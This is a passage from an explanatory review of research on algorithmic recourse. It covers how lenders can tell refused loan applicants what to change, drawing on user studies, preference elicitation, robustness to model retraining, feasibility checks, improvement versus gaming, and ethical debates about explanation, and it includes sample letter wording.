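The task was also simpler than most people's finances. Each course raised one skill by exactly one star and didn't affect the others. A loan applicant who learns that debt matters more than income still doesn't know whether clearing $1,000 of debt would help as much as earning $1,000 more. If the model used dozens of features instead of four, a ranking of three would leave out much more of it, although a single target would too.

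Participants also had more practice than a real applicant gets. They did two practice tasks in which the timetable conflicted with the message, and had to succeed in at least one before continuing. Experiment 1 then gave them 12 real tasks. By the end, they knew that such conflicts were possible. Someone who receives one refusal letter may not think to check whether its advice fits her plans.

None of the participants was planning for their own future. The counsellor's role is partly realistic, since Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues found that NGO workers and lawyers often help people who are trying to contest decisions about public services in India and the United States. But a counsellor lost only 4 cents for wasting a student's semester. A two-semester plan with more than a one-in-five chance of success earned a higher bonus on average than a certain three-semester plan, yet most people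 who were given a counterfactual still chose the certain plan. Real applicants might look harder for a quicker way because they know their own circumstances, or they might follow the letter's advice even more closely because another refusal would have serious consequences for them.

The experiments didn't test the kinds of letter that seem most promising. No message combined a target with a ranking, which would have offered one plan that was sure to work and some help in changing it. None named an action and an alternative to it. For the loan applicant, such a letter might read:

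> You can get this loan by paying off your car loan, or by raising your income to $44,722 if your debts stay the same. A smaller raise combined with a smaller cut in your debts may also be enough. You may want to consider which you could do soonest before you start.

No replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. Later researchers have mostly taken the result as a reason to learn more about the applicant. Budde and colleagues, for example, propose asking people what they can change before the search begins. Röber and colleagues compared explanations again in 2026, but they measured understanding and trust, not whether people succeeded when they applied again.

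Lenders are in a better position to answer this question because they see who applies again and what happens. Barocas and colleagues suggest starting with records of how earlier applicants went from refusal to approval. A lender could also send refused applicants different versions of the letter at random, then count how many in each group get a loan within a year and how long it takes them. The lender would have to include people who never reapply, since an average of only successful applicants would leave out anyone who found the advice impossible to follow.

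## Will people carry the advice out, and does tailoring it help?

People say they are most willing to carry out advice that asks for very little. Once it asks for more, the exact amount hardly changes how willing they say they are. Letting people say what they can change usually helps them find a plan they like, but each thing they rule out makes it more likely that no plan will work. This evidence all comes from imagined refusals and simulations, so it doesn't show how many real applicants would follow the advice in a letter.

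Even if the loan applicant understands that paying off her car loan would be enough, she may decide that the new loan isn't worth emptying her savings for.

### How much the advice asks

Search methods usually look for the smallest change that works, on the assumption that people will accept it and act on it most readily. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) tested this assumption with 362 employed people in Japan who had no existing loans and were interested in getting a car loan.

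Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their yearly income. They filled in a profile of 16 items, including education, job position, working hours, side jobs, English test scores and whether they used Facebook. The researchers asked them to wait two weeks for the review, then refused every application and gave each person five pieces of advice.

The refusals followed a hidden rule that a loan could not exceed a quarter of the applicant's income. For someone with income $I$, the loan was $I/3$, so they would have needed an income of $4I/3$. From a pool of 4,057 other people's profiles, the researchers picked five people who earned enough to pass. Each piece of advice listed how one of these people differed from the participant. One person had the fewest differences, one had the smallest total difference, and the researchers chose the other three at random.

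The total is the sum of the changes, each measured as a fraction of its feature's full range. One participant's advice was to rise from employee to section chief, which is three of the nine steps on the job ladder (0.33), and to move down one of the six steps in working hours (0.17). The total is 0.5.

Participants rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7 on whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out. The researchers dropped 72 ratings because the advice included something the participant could not change, which left 1,738.

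The amount of change the advice required made no detectable difference to whether people accepted it as an explanation. People were most willing to act when the required change was smallest. Their willingness fell as the required change grew, then levelled off. Both results held whether the researchers counted the changes or added up their sizes.

People's comments suggest why the two ratings followed different patterns. Small changes seemed easy. One participant wrote, "If it was just working hours, I'd do it in a heartbeat." But small changes could also seem too trivial to explain a refusal. Another participant, advised to go from junior college to a university degree, replied, "That's it?" Some people found very demanding advice convincing because it showed how far they were from the person who qualified. One of them accepted it "Because I realize how much I'm not enough".

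The doubters had a point, because only income counted under the hidden rule, and the researchers had left income out of the profiles so that the advice would cover a variety of features. A participant advised to telework for two to four hours a day instead of under two was right to find this a poor explanation, since doing it would not have got them the loan. The flat result for acceptance may be partly because the advice had little to do with the real reason for the decision. Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima (2025), in *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection*, have since proposed a search that takes account of how relevant each feature is to the decision criteria.

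The levelling off is easier to understand, since someone who won't make six changes to get a car loan is probably about as unwilling to make ten. Tominaga and colleagues recommend a firm upper limit on how much advice can require, and for a letter this seems more useful than cutting nine changes to seven. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* cites the study as showing that people rated small changes poorly, but participants were most willing to act on the smallest changes.

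The study was more realistic than most because it used people's own profiles and a believable wait, but it still differed from a real refusal letter. The advice was a table of all 16 items, with the participant's "current profile" beside an "ideal profile" and the changes highlighted. It had no sentences and listed no actions, so someone who learned that they should become a section chief was not told how. Participants also knew that no loan was at stake, so saying yes had no consequences for them.

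### The first reaction to a refusal

People may make up their minds about a decision before they read any advice. In a follow-up study (*AIの判定に対する初期の受容態度がアルゴリズミック・リコースにおけるユーザ認識に及ぼす影響*), Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2026) asked 534 people how they felt about an imagined car-loan refusal before and after they saw advice. Those who rejected the decision at first found the advice less reasonable and less actionable, and they ended with a more negative view of the decision. Some changed their minds, and their comments suggest they did so when the advice seemed to explain the lender's criteria or offer a realistic plan.

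The follow-up can't show that the first reaction caused the later ones, because some people may be harder to please throughout. But it is a reason to separate the explanation from the advice in a letter. The lender can explain the refusal in one sentence and then suggest as small a change as it likes, because the advice doesn't have to justify the decision.

Budde and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by the same team, *The Role of Initial Acceptance Attitudes Toward AI Decisions in Algorithmic Recourse*, which seems to report the same experiment. The more reasonable people found the advice, the more they accepted the decision in the end. They accepted it less when the advice was not actionable at all, but once they could carry the advice out, greater ease was not associated with more acceptance.

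Advice can also slightly soften the reaction to a refusal. In the experiment with five imaginary banks, described earlier, Langer and Valera found that people rated advice above a bare reason. But whether a letter gave advice instead of a bare reason accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variation in people's ratings of the bank and its fairness, compared with 13% to 28% for whether it gave any explanation at all. Even for letters with advice, average ratings of the bank and the decision were only slightly above the middle of the scale.

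Just over half of the participants had applied for a loan before. This experience did not predict their ratings, but when the researchers controlled for it, the small gain in how fair people found the procedure was no longer significant. Participants also rated whether they now knew what to do differently and whether it would be easy to succeed next time, but the study didn't ask whether they would carry the advice out.

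Langer and Valera suspect that advice would matter more to people who had really been refused a loan. They also suggest letting applicants tell the system about their situation, so that someone who needs the full amount isn't advised to borrow less.

### How a person's limits enter the search

An applicant can tell the lender what she cannot change, how far she could change the rest, and which changes would be harder. Each answer alters the search in a different way. Here is what happens in the loan example, using the distance measure from the first section and again treating income and the debt ratio as independent:

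| What she tells the lender | What the search does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Compares the usual distances, 1.0 for income and 0.8 for the ratio | A ratio of 32% |
| "I can't get my ratio below 35%." | Discards every target with a lower ratio | A ratio of 35% and an income of $43,750 |
| "Cutting my debts would be hard." | Doubles the distance for the ratio to 1.6 | An income of $50,000 |
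| "I can't raise my income, or get my ratio below 35%." | Fixes income and discards every ratio below 35% | No plan |

The search can never cross a hard limit, such as a ratio of 35%. A soft limit, such as finding it hard to cut debts, gives one change a higher difficulty score, but the search will still recommend that change if the alternatives score even higher.

*GAM Coach* puts all of these answers into practice. It is a web tool built by Wang, Vaughan and colleagues (2023), in *GAM Coach*, for a type of model that gives each feature its own points and adds them up, with some extra points for pairs of features. The model divides each feature into bands, such as ranges of income, and every value in a band earns the same points. Leaving aside the pairs, the tool solves

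$$\min_{v}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{b} d_{ib}\,v_{ib}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i}\sum_{b} g_{ib}\,v_{ib}\ \ge\ -S,\qquad \sum_{b} v_{ib}\le 1\ \text{ for each } i$$

Here $v_{ib}$ is 1 if the plan moves feature $i$ into band $b$, and 0 otherwise. The move has cost $d_{ib}$ and adds $g_{ib}$ points to the score. $S$ is the applicant's current score, which is below 0 because the model rejected her, so the gains have to make up the shortfall. The last condition prevents the plan from putting one feature in two bands.

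A person can rate how hard each feature is to change, from very easy to impossible. The tool multiplies the feature's costs by 0.1 for very easy, 0.5 for easy, 1 for neutral, 2 for hard and 10 for very hard, and removes the feature if it is rated impossible. If the person sets an acceptable range for a feature, the tool deletes every band outside it. People can also limit how many features a plan may change.

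Wang and colleagues illustrate this with Eve, who has applied for a $15,000 loan. One of her first plans would cut the loan to $9,000 and make two other changes. She sets a minimum loan of $12,000 and marks the change from renting to a mortgage as very easy, because she and her partner are about to move into a home they have bought. Under a new plan, she would only need to borrow about $200 less and record the mortgage. The bank could not have known about the move, just as the lender in the loan example had no record of the applicant's coming promotion.

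#### Ranking the changes

Putting changes in order of difficulty takes less thought than giving each one a number, but it leaves the designer to guess how much harder one is than the next. Budde and colleagues turn a rank into a cost multiplier with a formula that simplifies to

$$w=w_{\min}+(w_{\max}-w_{\min})\left(\frac{s-1}{s_{\max}-1}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $s$ is the feature's rank (1 is easiest) and $s_{\max}$ is the rank of the hardest. The designer chooses $\alpha$. Suppose someone ranks four features and the multipliers run from 1 to 7. With $\alpha=1$ they are 1, 3, 5 and 7. With $\alpha=2$ they are about 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7, so the two middle features look much cheaper. Both sets fit the same ranking, but they can lead to different advice.

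*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses a person's answers to questions to learn how hard each change would be for her. In experiments without real users, the method needed only a handful of questions to find easier plans than methods that treat everyone alike, and it more often found plans that would change the decision.

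#### Actions and results

The wording of the question also matters. Budde and colleagues point out that earlier tailoring methods don't separate what a person can do directly from what changes as a result. In the loan example, the applicant might say she can't pay off any debts. If the lender took this to mean that her ratio had to stay at 40%, it would tell her to earn $50,000, although $44,722 would be enough.

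### Choosing among tailored plans

Wang and colleagues tested their tool on 41 people recruited online, after excluding nine who did badly on a quiz about how to use it. Participants chose one of 500 refused applicants to pretend to be, and could edit that applicant's profile. The tool showed them five standard plans. They could choose one, or enter their preferences and ask for five more as often as they liked.

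Thirty-three of the 41 people chose plans that reflected their preferences, and eight chose standard ones. They typically needed three rounds, or about 15 plans, and took under nine minutes on average. Of the 63 plans they chose, 78% reflected a difficulty setting and 70% an acceptable range. The chosen plans changed an average of 2.1 features.

This is weaker evidence for tailoring than it looks, because in a typical session ten of the 15 plans came after the person had entered preferences. Someone choosing at random would therefore pick a tailored plan about two-thirds of the time, and four in five people actually picked one. The study had no control group that could ask for more plans without entering preferences, so part of the benefit may have come from seeing more options.

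The disagreements between participants are better evidence. Six of the chosen plans came from people who had marked the loan amount as very easy to change and nine from people who had marked it as impossible to change, so no single default could suit both groups.

People explained their choices by saying they liked plans they could control and disliked advice to earn more. One participant objected, "My income is fixed." Some also favored changes that would do them good anyway, a reason the distance measures leave out. One chose to use less of their available credit partly because "lower utilization is good for me anyway". A lender could mention such a benefit when it is real, since the applicant would keep it even if she never applied again.

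Participants needed some time to learn the tool. Of those who set an acceptable range, 88% immediately changed it again, and one participant didn't understand "credit utilization" even after reading the explanation. Seven people reported strange plans, including one who had received a plan to borrow $13 more and another plan to borrow $1,613 less.

#### Which questions to ask

A smaller study, *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (Koh, Kim and Jo, 2024), compared hard limits with difficulty settings more directly. Thirty people, mostly young men from the researchers' own institution, tried four versions of a loan tool. In one, they could only read the suggestions. In the others, they could set limits, set priorities (a weight for how hard each change would be), or do both. Each person used every version twice, with a different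 imaginary applicant each time, and could ask for suggestions up to five times.

| Version | Tasks in which people found a useful plan | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Limits only | 55 of 60 | 2.25 |
| Priorities only | 54 of 60 | 2.28 |
| Both | 57 of 60 | 2.12 |

Three tasks separate the best version from the worst, so the success rates say little about which questions to ask. People also rated the plans about equally actionable and satisfying in all three versions, and higher than in the version without any input. (They probably saw more suggestions in these versions too, which could account for some of that.)

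Limits and priorities differed mainly in how the questions felt to answer. Setting limits was associated with less frustration, and setting priorities with more mental demand and effort. When people had both, they used the priority weights much less than when they had only priorities, but used the limits about as often as when they had only limits. It seems easier to say "I can't earn more than $42,000" than to decide whether earning more is twice or three times as hard as paying off a debt.

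Both of these tools let people explore, but a tool can also guide them through the choice. In *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) designed a guided version that draws out a person's preferences while steering them towards a plan that works. They compared it, in a fictional lending task, with a version that shows alternative plans and lets people change the settings freely. A guided version would suit a letter or phone call better, since neither has room for sliders. Exploratory tools also have some appeal, since 32 of the 41 participants in the *GAM Coach* study tried out made-up values to see what the model would do, although the task didn't require it.

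Budde and colleagues report that Uth, Valera and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing explanations in AI-based decisions*, found that people were more satisfied when they could state their preferences, but did not consistently react better to advice that followed them. Being asked may itself please people, so a lender could collect preferences, ignore them and still see its satisfaction scores rise. To find out whether tailoring improves the advice, the lender would have to check whether people can do what the tailored advice says.

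### When the limits leave no plan

Budde and colleagues measured how limits on what people can change affect the search for recourse. They used a partly artificial loan dataset in which income, savings, loan amount and loan duration can change. They had no data on real preferences, so they drew each person's limits at random.

The study compared two ways of finding a plan. One was an exhaustive search that used an exact model of how the features affect one another and accepted only realistic targets, meaning profiles at least as typical of the data as the person's current one. The other was a neural network trained to produce plans quickly, which favored realistic targets but did not require them.

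| Features each person could change | Exhaustive search: people with a valid plan | Network: people with a valid plan | Network: people with a realistic target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When people could change only two features, the exhaustive search found a valid plan for just over half of them. The network still found one for nearly everyone, but about half of its targets were unrealistic. A lender that looked only at validity would think the limit had barely affected the network. On data from real loan applicants, the researchers tested only the network. Its validity fell from 88.0% to 75.3% when they limited each person to a random selection of features.

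The average size of the changes increased only slightly, but the researchers measured it on plans that worked, which leaves out everyone for whom the search found no working plan.

Asking people about their limits doesn't take recourse away from them. Someone who can't raise her income gains nothing from a standard plan that tells her to, even though the plan counts as valid. The fall from 95.9% to 53.9% mostly reflects people who would appear to have recourse only because nobody had asked about their limits. The figure for a real lender could be higher or lower, because people's limits aren't random.

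Rankings harmed the exhaustive search less. When people ranked all four features and ruled none out, it found valid plans for as many people as before. But it still recommended that 39% to 49% of them change one of their least preferred features, depending on how the formula turned ranks into costs, down from 61% without the rankings. For the network, that share fell from 85% to between 3% and 4%, but the share of realistic targets also fell, from 89% to between 53% and 63%.

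For someone who ranks a change last because it is impossible, such a plan is useless. The lender should therefore ask what she can change before asking what she would find easier. People in the prototype study also found limits less frustrating to give. A short form could go out with the refusal:

> Could you change any of these in the next 12 months?
>
> - Your yearly income: no / yes, up to $______
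> - Your yearly debt payments: no / yes, down to $______
> - The amount you want to borrow: no / yes, down to $______

The form asks for debt payments rather than the ratio because she controls the payments. Nobody has tested the form, and people may overstate their limits if they don't understand that each "no" could rule out the only plan that works. If the search finds no plan, the lender could show her which limit is preventing one and let her reconsider it.

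#### Unequal limits

Differences in what people can change may also make recourse unfair in a way an ordinary check would miss. Budde and colleagues gave the people in their loan data a made-up race that had no effect on their finances or on the lender's decision. They let each person change two features, which were more often income and savings for white people and more often the loan's amount and duration for others.

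A check that assumed everyone could change all four features would have found no difference by race. Once the search accounted for people's limits, the plans for non-white people required larger changes and led to less realistic targets. Women already faced larger changes than men in this dataset, and with the limits included, non-white women had the worst plans. The researchers invented these limits, so the result shows how such a gap could arise but doesn't show that a particular lender has one.

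When no plan fits a person's limits, better wording won't help. Budde and colleagues suggest combining recourse with outside support, for example from governments, so that the person doesn't have to make the whole change alone. They note that such support would give people a reason to exaggerate their limits. Without it, people gain little by exaggerating, because they would only get a plan that suits them less well.

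### What people do after a real refusal

None of these studies followed a real refused applicant to see what they did. De Toni and colleagues describe evaluation on real users as still missing from the recourse literature. They explain that it is hard to arrange because the person has to feel unfairly treated in a decision that matters to their life. The later experiments described here don't fill the gap:

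| Study | What the researchers recorded | What a field trial would need to record |
|---|---|---|
| Tominaga and colleagues | Whether people said they would carry out the advice | Whether they did |
| Langer and Valera | How people felt about a letter from an imaginary bank | How they felt, and what they did, after a real refusal |
| Wang and colleagues | Which plan people chose for an imaginary applicant | Whether they could complete the plan they chose |
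| Koh and colleagues | Whether people found a plan useful | Whether it was still useful some months later |

The internship experiments described earlier came closer to measuring success, but participants only chose courses for imaginary students and did not have to attend any classes.

The study by Tominaga and colleagues is the closest to a real refusal, since the participants wanted a car loan and the advice was based on their own details. Even so, its willingness ratings can't be converted into a share of people who would act. People might do less than their ratings suggest, because agreeing to work two more hours a day is easier than working them. They might also do more, since someone who badly needs a loan may do things that seemed unreasonable in a questionnaire.

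A lender that sent different letters at random, as suggested earlier, could measure behaviour without waiting for people to reapply. If one letter named a particular loan to pay off and the other gave only the usual reasons, the lender could use later credit records to compare how many people in each group had paid it off. It would need the second group because some people would have paid off the loan anyway. The lender would also need permission to keep checking their records, and it would have to look for harm, such as someone missing rent to pay off a car loan.

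## Can sound-looking advice fail the person who follows it?

Advice can be correct on the day the lender sends it and still fail the person who follows it. The applicant may fall slightly short of the target, or the lender may retrain its model before she reapplies. Some advice was impossible to follow from the start, and some raises a person's score without making her any more likely to repay. These failures can happen even if the lender knows her circumstances and the letter contains no writing errors.

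### Falling slightly short

Paying off the car loan brings the applicant's ratio down to 32%, the highest the lender accepts. If her mortgage payments also rise by $100 a year, her ratio will be 32.25% and the lender will refuse her again. Searches for the smallest change tend to leave people this close to the limit.

*Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* simulates such slips in plans with several steps by adding a random error to the person's profile after each step. Bigger steps bring bigger errors (a step four times as large doubles the typical error), and the errors build up. They are also more likely to produce combinations of values that are common in the data, so someone aiming for unusually high income and savings is more likely to end up a little below both targets than a little above both.

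The researchers ran each plan 1,000 times and counted how often the model refused the final profile. These are some of the results for the German credit data, with a small neural network making the decisions:

| Method | Refused people who got a valid plan | Features changed | Failure rate with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 100% | 20.0 | 75% |
| DiCE | 100% | 7.8 | 32% |
| CROCO, designed to withstand errors | 49% | 20.0 | 25% |
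| ROSE, the paper's own method | 71% | 2.0 | 23% |

ROSE has the lowest failure rate, but it found no valid plan for 29% of people. The failure rates seem to leave those people out, since counting them as failures would push ROSE's rate above 23%. If so, about 55 of every 100 refused people would succeed with ROSE and 68 with DiCE. But DiCE's plans require about twice as much total change, so fewer people might finish them. On the other two datasets, ROSE found a plan for everyone and failed at most 4% of the time.

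These simulations had no human participants, and the size of the errors is an assumption. A simple remedy is to leave a margin. If the applicant cuts her payments to $12,000 a year instead of $12,800, her income can fall to about $38,730 before the lender refuses her. The letter should state the margin separately from the requirement, so that someone who can only just reach 32% doesn't think she has to reach 30%.

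### When the lender changes its model

Robust recourse looks for a target that would survive a limited change to the model. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, write the problem as

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{\theta:\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|\le\alpha}\ \ell(f_\theta(x),1)+\lambda\,c(x,x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is the applicant's row, $x$ is a possible target, and $\theta_0$ is the model's current weights. The new weights $\theta$ can differ from $\theta_0$ by at most $\alpha$. The term $\ell$ penalizes a low chance of approval, $c$ measures effort, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For each target, the search finds the new weights that would be worst for the applicant, then picks the target whose worst case is best.

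The answer depends on how the search measures a change in the weights. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) lets every weight move by up to $\alpha$. In their experiments, Kyaw and colleagues instead cap the total movement across all weights. The worst new model then changes only one weight, the one on the feature with the largest value. In the loan example, with $\alpha$ at 0.005 and income fixed at $40,000, the applicant would need:

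| Change the target must survive | Debt ratio | Cut in yearly payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | $3,200 |
| Weights move by 0.005 in total | 28% | $4,800 |
| Each weight moves by up to 0.005 | 25.4% | $5,840 |

The margin costs her at least another $1,600 a year in payments she has to clear, even if the lender never changes its model.

Kyaw and colleagues report a "price" that combines effort with the penalty for a low chance of approval. With logistic regression, this measure was 14% to 210% higher when the advice had to withstand changes to every model weight than when the total change was capped. With a neural network, it was at least 18 times higher. These figures compare robust methods with each other, so they don't show how much harder robust advice is to follow than ordinary advice.

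A margin does not guarantee approval either. With the neural network, no method produced targets that always led to approval in the worst case. When the researchers tested logistic regression targets on a model trained with later small-business loans, another method did better among the plans that required less change. They suggest that the later model may have changed much more than $\alpha$ allowed. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that trends can make both ordinary and robust advice fail, and that using past data to predict the change only partly helps.

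A promise to honour the target until a certain date, as suggested earlier, would be easier on the applicant because the lender would carry the risk that retraining its model changes the target. Such a promise is harder to make when places or money are limited. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) studies many people seeking recourse from one provider, where one person's success can affect what others need to do. A housing fund that can help 100 families can't promise help to 300 that reach the same income figure, and its letters should mention the limit.

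### When no change would work

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, test whether a person has any recourse by listing every profile she could reach:

$$R_A(x)=\{x+a \mid a\in A(x)\}$$

As before, $x$ is her present row and $A(x)$ is the set of changes open to her. The program runs the model on every profile she can reach through these changes. She has recourse if the model approves any of them, and none if it refuses them all. If the program has listed only some of the reachable profiles and the model refuses all of those, it is unknown whether she has recourse.

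To build the set, a solver finds the smallest allowed change, records it, rules it out and repeats until no changes are left. The number of combinations grows very quickly, so the program splits the features into groups that don't affect one another, lists the possibilities for each group and combines them.

In a small example, a lender knows only whether people have applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Neither answer can change from yes to no. The most accurate model refuses only the people who answer yes to both, so those 42 people have no way to get approved, including 15 recorded in the data as good borrowers.

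Search programs can recommend impossible changes if they don't know how features are linked. Given only simple rules about each feature, the method of Ustun and colleagues appeared to find recourse for about 99% of the people refused by a logistic regression on the FICO home-equity data, although 22.2% of them had none. A proof that someone has no recourse is sound only if every change it rules out is impossible, and a plan is guaranteed to be possible only if the program knows all the limits.

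DiCE made both kinds of mistake on the same data with XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees. It suggested a change to 57.3% of refused people, but nearly three quarters of those suggestions were impossible. It found nothing for the other 42.7%, although about half of them had recourse. A lender using it would have told many people to make changes they couldn't make, and might have wrongly told others that nothing could be done.

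The best remedy may be to use a different model. On the FICO data, XGBoost and a random forest were about equally accurate, but 22.3% of the people refused under XGBoost had no recourse, compared with 31.3% under the random forest. On the givemecredit data, XGBoost did worse, with 16.5% lacking recourse compared with 0.2% under the random forest. A lender therefore has to compare models on its own data.

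Kothari and colleagues include only limits that apply to everyone, so finding recourse doesn't mean that a particular applicant could manage the change. Their proof that someone has no recourse also requires features with a limited number of values, so incomes have to be grouped into bands.

### Approved but no better off

The applicant could pay off her car by borrowing from her brother. If the lender doesn't see that loan, her recorded ratio falls to 32% and the model approves her, although she owes as much as before.

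König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call these two results acceptance and improvement. In their example, a hospital uses symptoms and other information to predict which visitors have Covid. Cough drops might help a visitor get let in without making them less infectious, while vaccination lowers the actual risk. For a loan, improvement means becoming more likely to repay.

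Their method looks for the least costly action $a$ that satisfies

$$P(Y=1\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(a))\ \ge\ \gamma$$

where $Y=1$ is the good outcome in the real world, $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the person takes the action, and $\gamma$ is the confidence required. An ordinary search puts the model's decision where $Y$ stands. If the decision system predicts accurately after people have acted, the chance of approval is at least $(\gamma-t)/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the predicted probability needed for approval. With $\gamma$ at 0.95 and $t$ at 0.5, that is 90%.

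In a simulated hiring task, ordinary recourse methods advised applicants only to change their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for example by adding more recorded changes. Almost nobody became better qualified by following this advice. A method designed to improve applicants' qualifications advised getting a degree or more experience, which takes far more effort. That method also requires knowing what causes the outcome, which lenders rarely do.

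Superficial changes can also stop working once many people make them. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) simulated students who followed advice and then faced a retrained college admissions model. A third of the new training data came from people who had acted on the advice. Acceptance fell by nearly 80% for the ordinary methods and didn't change for the improvement method. The researchers had made superficial changes easier to make so that the ordinary methods would choose them, so the result isn't an estimate of how often such failures happen.

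Even a real improvement can lose its value. In another of their examples, 55% of people with a degree are qualified for a job, and the employer accepts anyone from a group in which at least 50% are qualified. The employer advises rejected applicants to get a degree. These applicants are less self-directed on average, and only about 18% of them are qualified once they have the degree. If they make up a fifth of the new data, the qualified share of degree holders falls to about 43%. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including those who earned one on the employer's advice.

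The employer could avoid this by not using GitHub activity in its decisions, but the model might become less accurate. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes designing the model and the advice together, and reports that this reduces the incentive to game the system and improves predictions.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup don't think gaming a model is always wrong, since some models are used for morally questionable purposes. An applicant facing an unfair rule may reasonably care more about approval than about improving by the lender's standards.

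### Is recourse the right thing to offer?

Philosophers disagree about how much a lender owes people beyond advice that works. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) make a case for recourse in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) summarise and then criticise that case in *Explanation Hacking*. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people live by long-term plans built from smaller, interdependent plans, and need to know fairly reliably which steps will work. Decisions about loans and jobs greatly affect these plans, so people have a right to know enough about such decisions to plan around them. Recourse gives them that knowledge, and it should let them reverse decisions in a range of circumstances, not just once.

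A letter with a single target that may expire next month falls well short of this. The best reply to the argument is that understanding a refusal they can't reverse also helps people plan, because they know which plans to give up. But someone who learns only that her age counted against her still doesn't know what to do instead, so she needs both the reason and the advice.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh worry about who chooses what she hears. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

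1. One decision can have thousands of true counterfactual explanations.
2. Someone has to choose among them, and the provider controls the method.
3. The provider may want to hide a bias, and a preference for changeable features gives it a respectable reason to leave out the others.
4. It can therefore send a true explanation that hides the main reason for the decision.

In their example, a bank rejects a 65-year-old's application mainly because of age, but tells the applicant that $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income would have been enough for approval. They compare choosing this explanation to researchers trying different analyses until one gives the result they want. The advice also makes the refusal look like the applicant's responsibility. They imagine a landlord who used flammable materials and, after a fire, tells tenants that it would not have spread if they had installed fountain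 walls.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want providers to give the main reasons every time and to register their method for choosing explanations in advance. The strongest objection is that providers can also select which main reasons to give. US rules already let a lender choose between methods that can produce different principal reasons for the same refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that their alternative reduces the problem without removing it, and they don't object to sending advice alongside the reasons. Their argument strongly supports fixing the method beforehand but gives weaker support for ranking explanations above advice.

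Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) argue in *From Explanation to Recommendation* that recourse messages are recommendations, not explanations. As Sullivan and Kasirzadeh present the argument, the message about debt should meet the standards of a recommendation because it gives the 65-year-old a way to reverse the decision but leaves out the most influential reason for it. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien suggest judging feasibility by the capability approach, an ethical theory concerned with what people are really able to do and be. By that standard, telling the applicant to empty her savings could be bad advice even if doing so would get her the loan.

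Calling a target a recommendation demands more of the lender, because a recommendation has to be both true and worth following. This answers the objection that a lender could use the label to excuse a careless target as "only a suggestion". Karimi and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that recommendations require causal knowledge that explanations don't. A harder objection, which follows from Barocas and colleagues' comparison with lawyers, is that a lender has no duty to act in the interests of the person it advises.

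Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that recourse usually takes a person's goal as settled, whether it is credit, a job or a university place. People may not yet know what they want when they face some life-changing decisions that are hard to undo. Recourse can therefore help someone pursue a future that she never had a real chance to question, while giving her the appearance of choice, and adding more routes to the same goal wouldn't fix this.

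For a car loan, it seems enough to reply that the applicant asked for it, but the objection is stronger when an employer advises someone to spend two years on a master's degree. Among other things, Ji asks institutions to be honest about the limits of prediction and to make amends when their guidance fails. A lender could make amends by approving someone who reached the target it gave her, even if its model has changed.

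### Putting the limits in the letter

For the loan applicant, the letter might read:

> We refused your loan because your debt payments are 40% of your income. You can get this loan if your debt payments are $12,800 a year or less **and** your income is $40,000 or more. Paying off your car loan would bring your payments down to $12,800. If you reapply by 1 June 2027, we will use today's rules, even if we have changed them. These figures leave no room for a fall in income. If you can reduce your payments to $12,000, you would still qualify with an income of $38,800. Before you pay off the car loan, please check that you would have enough savings left.

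The date is useful only if it gives her time to act. The lender should also be careful what it guarantees, because if it promises approval for a change that doesn't make repayment more likely, it commits itself to a bad loan. To avoid this, it could ask her to count money borrowed from family among her debts.

If the lender won't make a promise, it should say so before she spends anything:

> These are our rules today. We may change them, so please check with us before you pay off a loan.

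When an action works for most people but not all, König and colleagues suggest stating the chance of approval and the group it applies to. A lender with good enough evidence could write that the action works for "at least 9 in 10 applicants with your income and length of credit history", which is more honest than "you should qualify".

Someone with no recourse needs a different letter:

> We refused your loan because you defaulted on a loan in the past. Under our current rules, nothing you could change would lead to approval, so we don't recommend reapplying unless the rules change. If our record of the default is wrong, please tell us. You can also ask for a member of staff to review the decision.

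As with the loan chatbot's reply, the lender can say that no change would work only after an exhaustive search. Otherwise, it can say only that it hasn't found one that would. Nobody has tested whether people notice this difference in wording, or whether a blunt refusal stops them from trying another lender. The letter could also mention that other lenders may have different rules.
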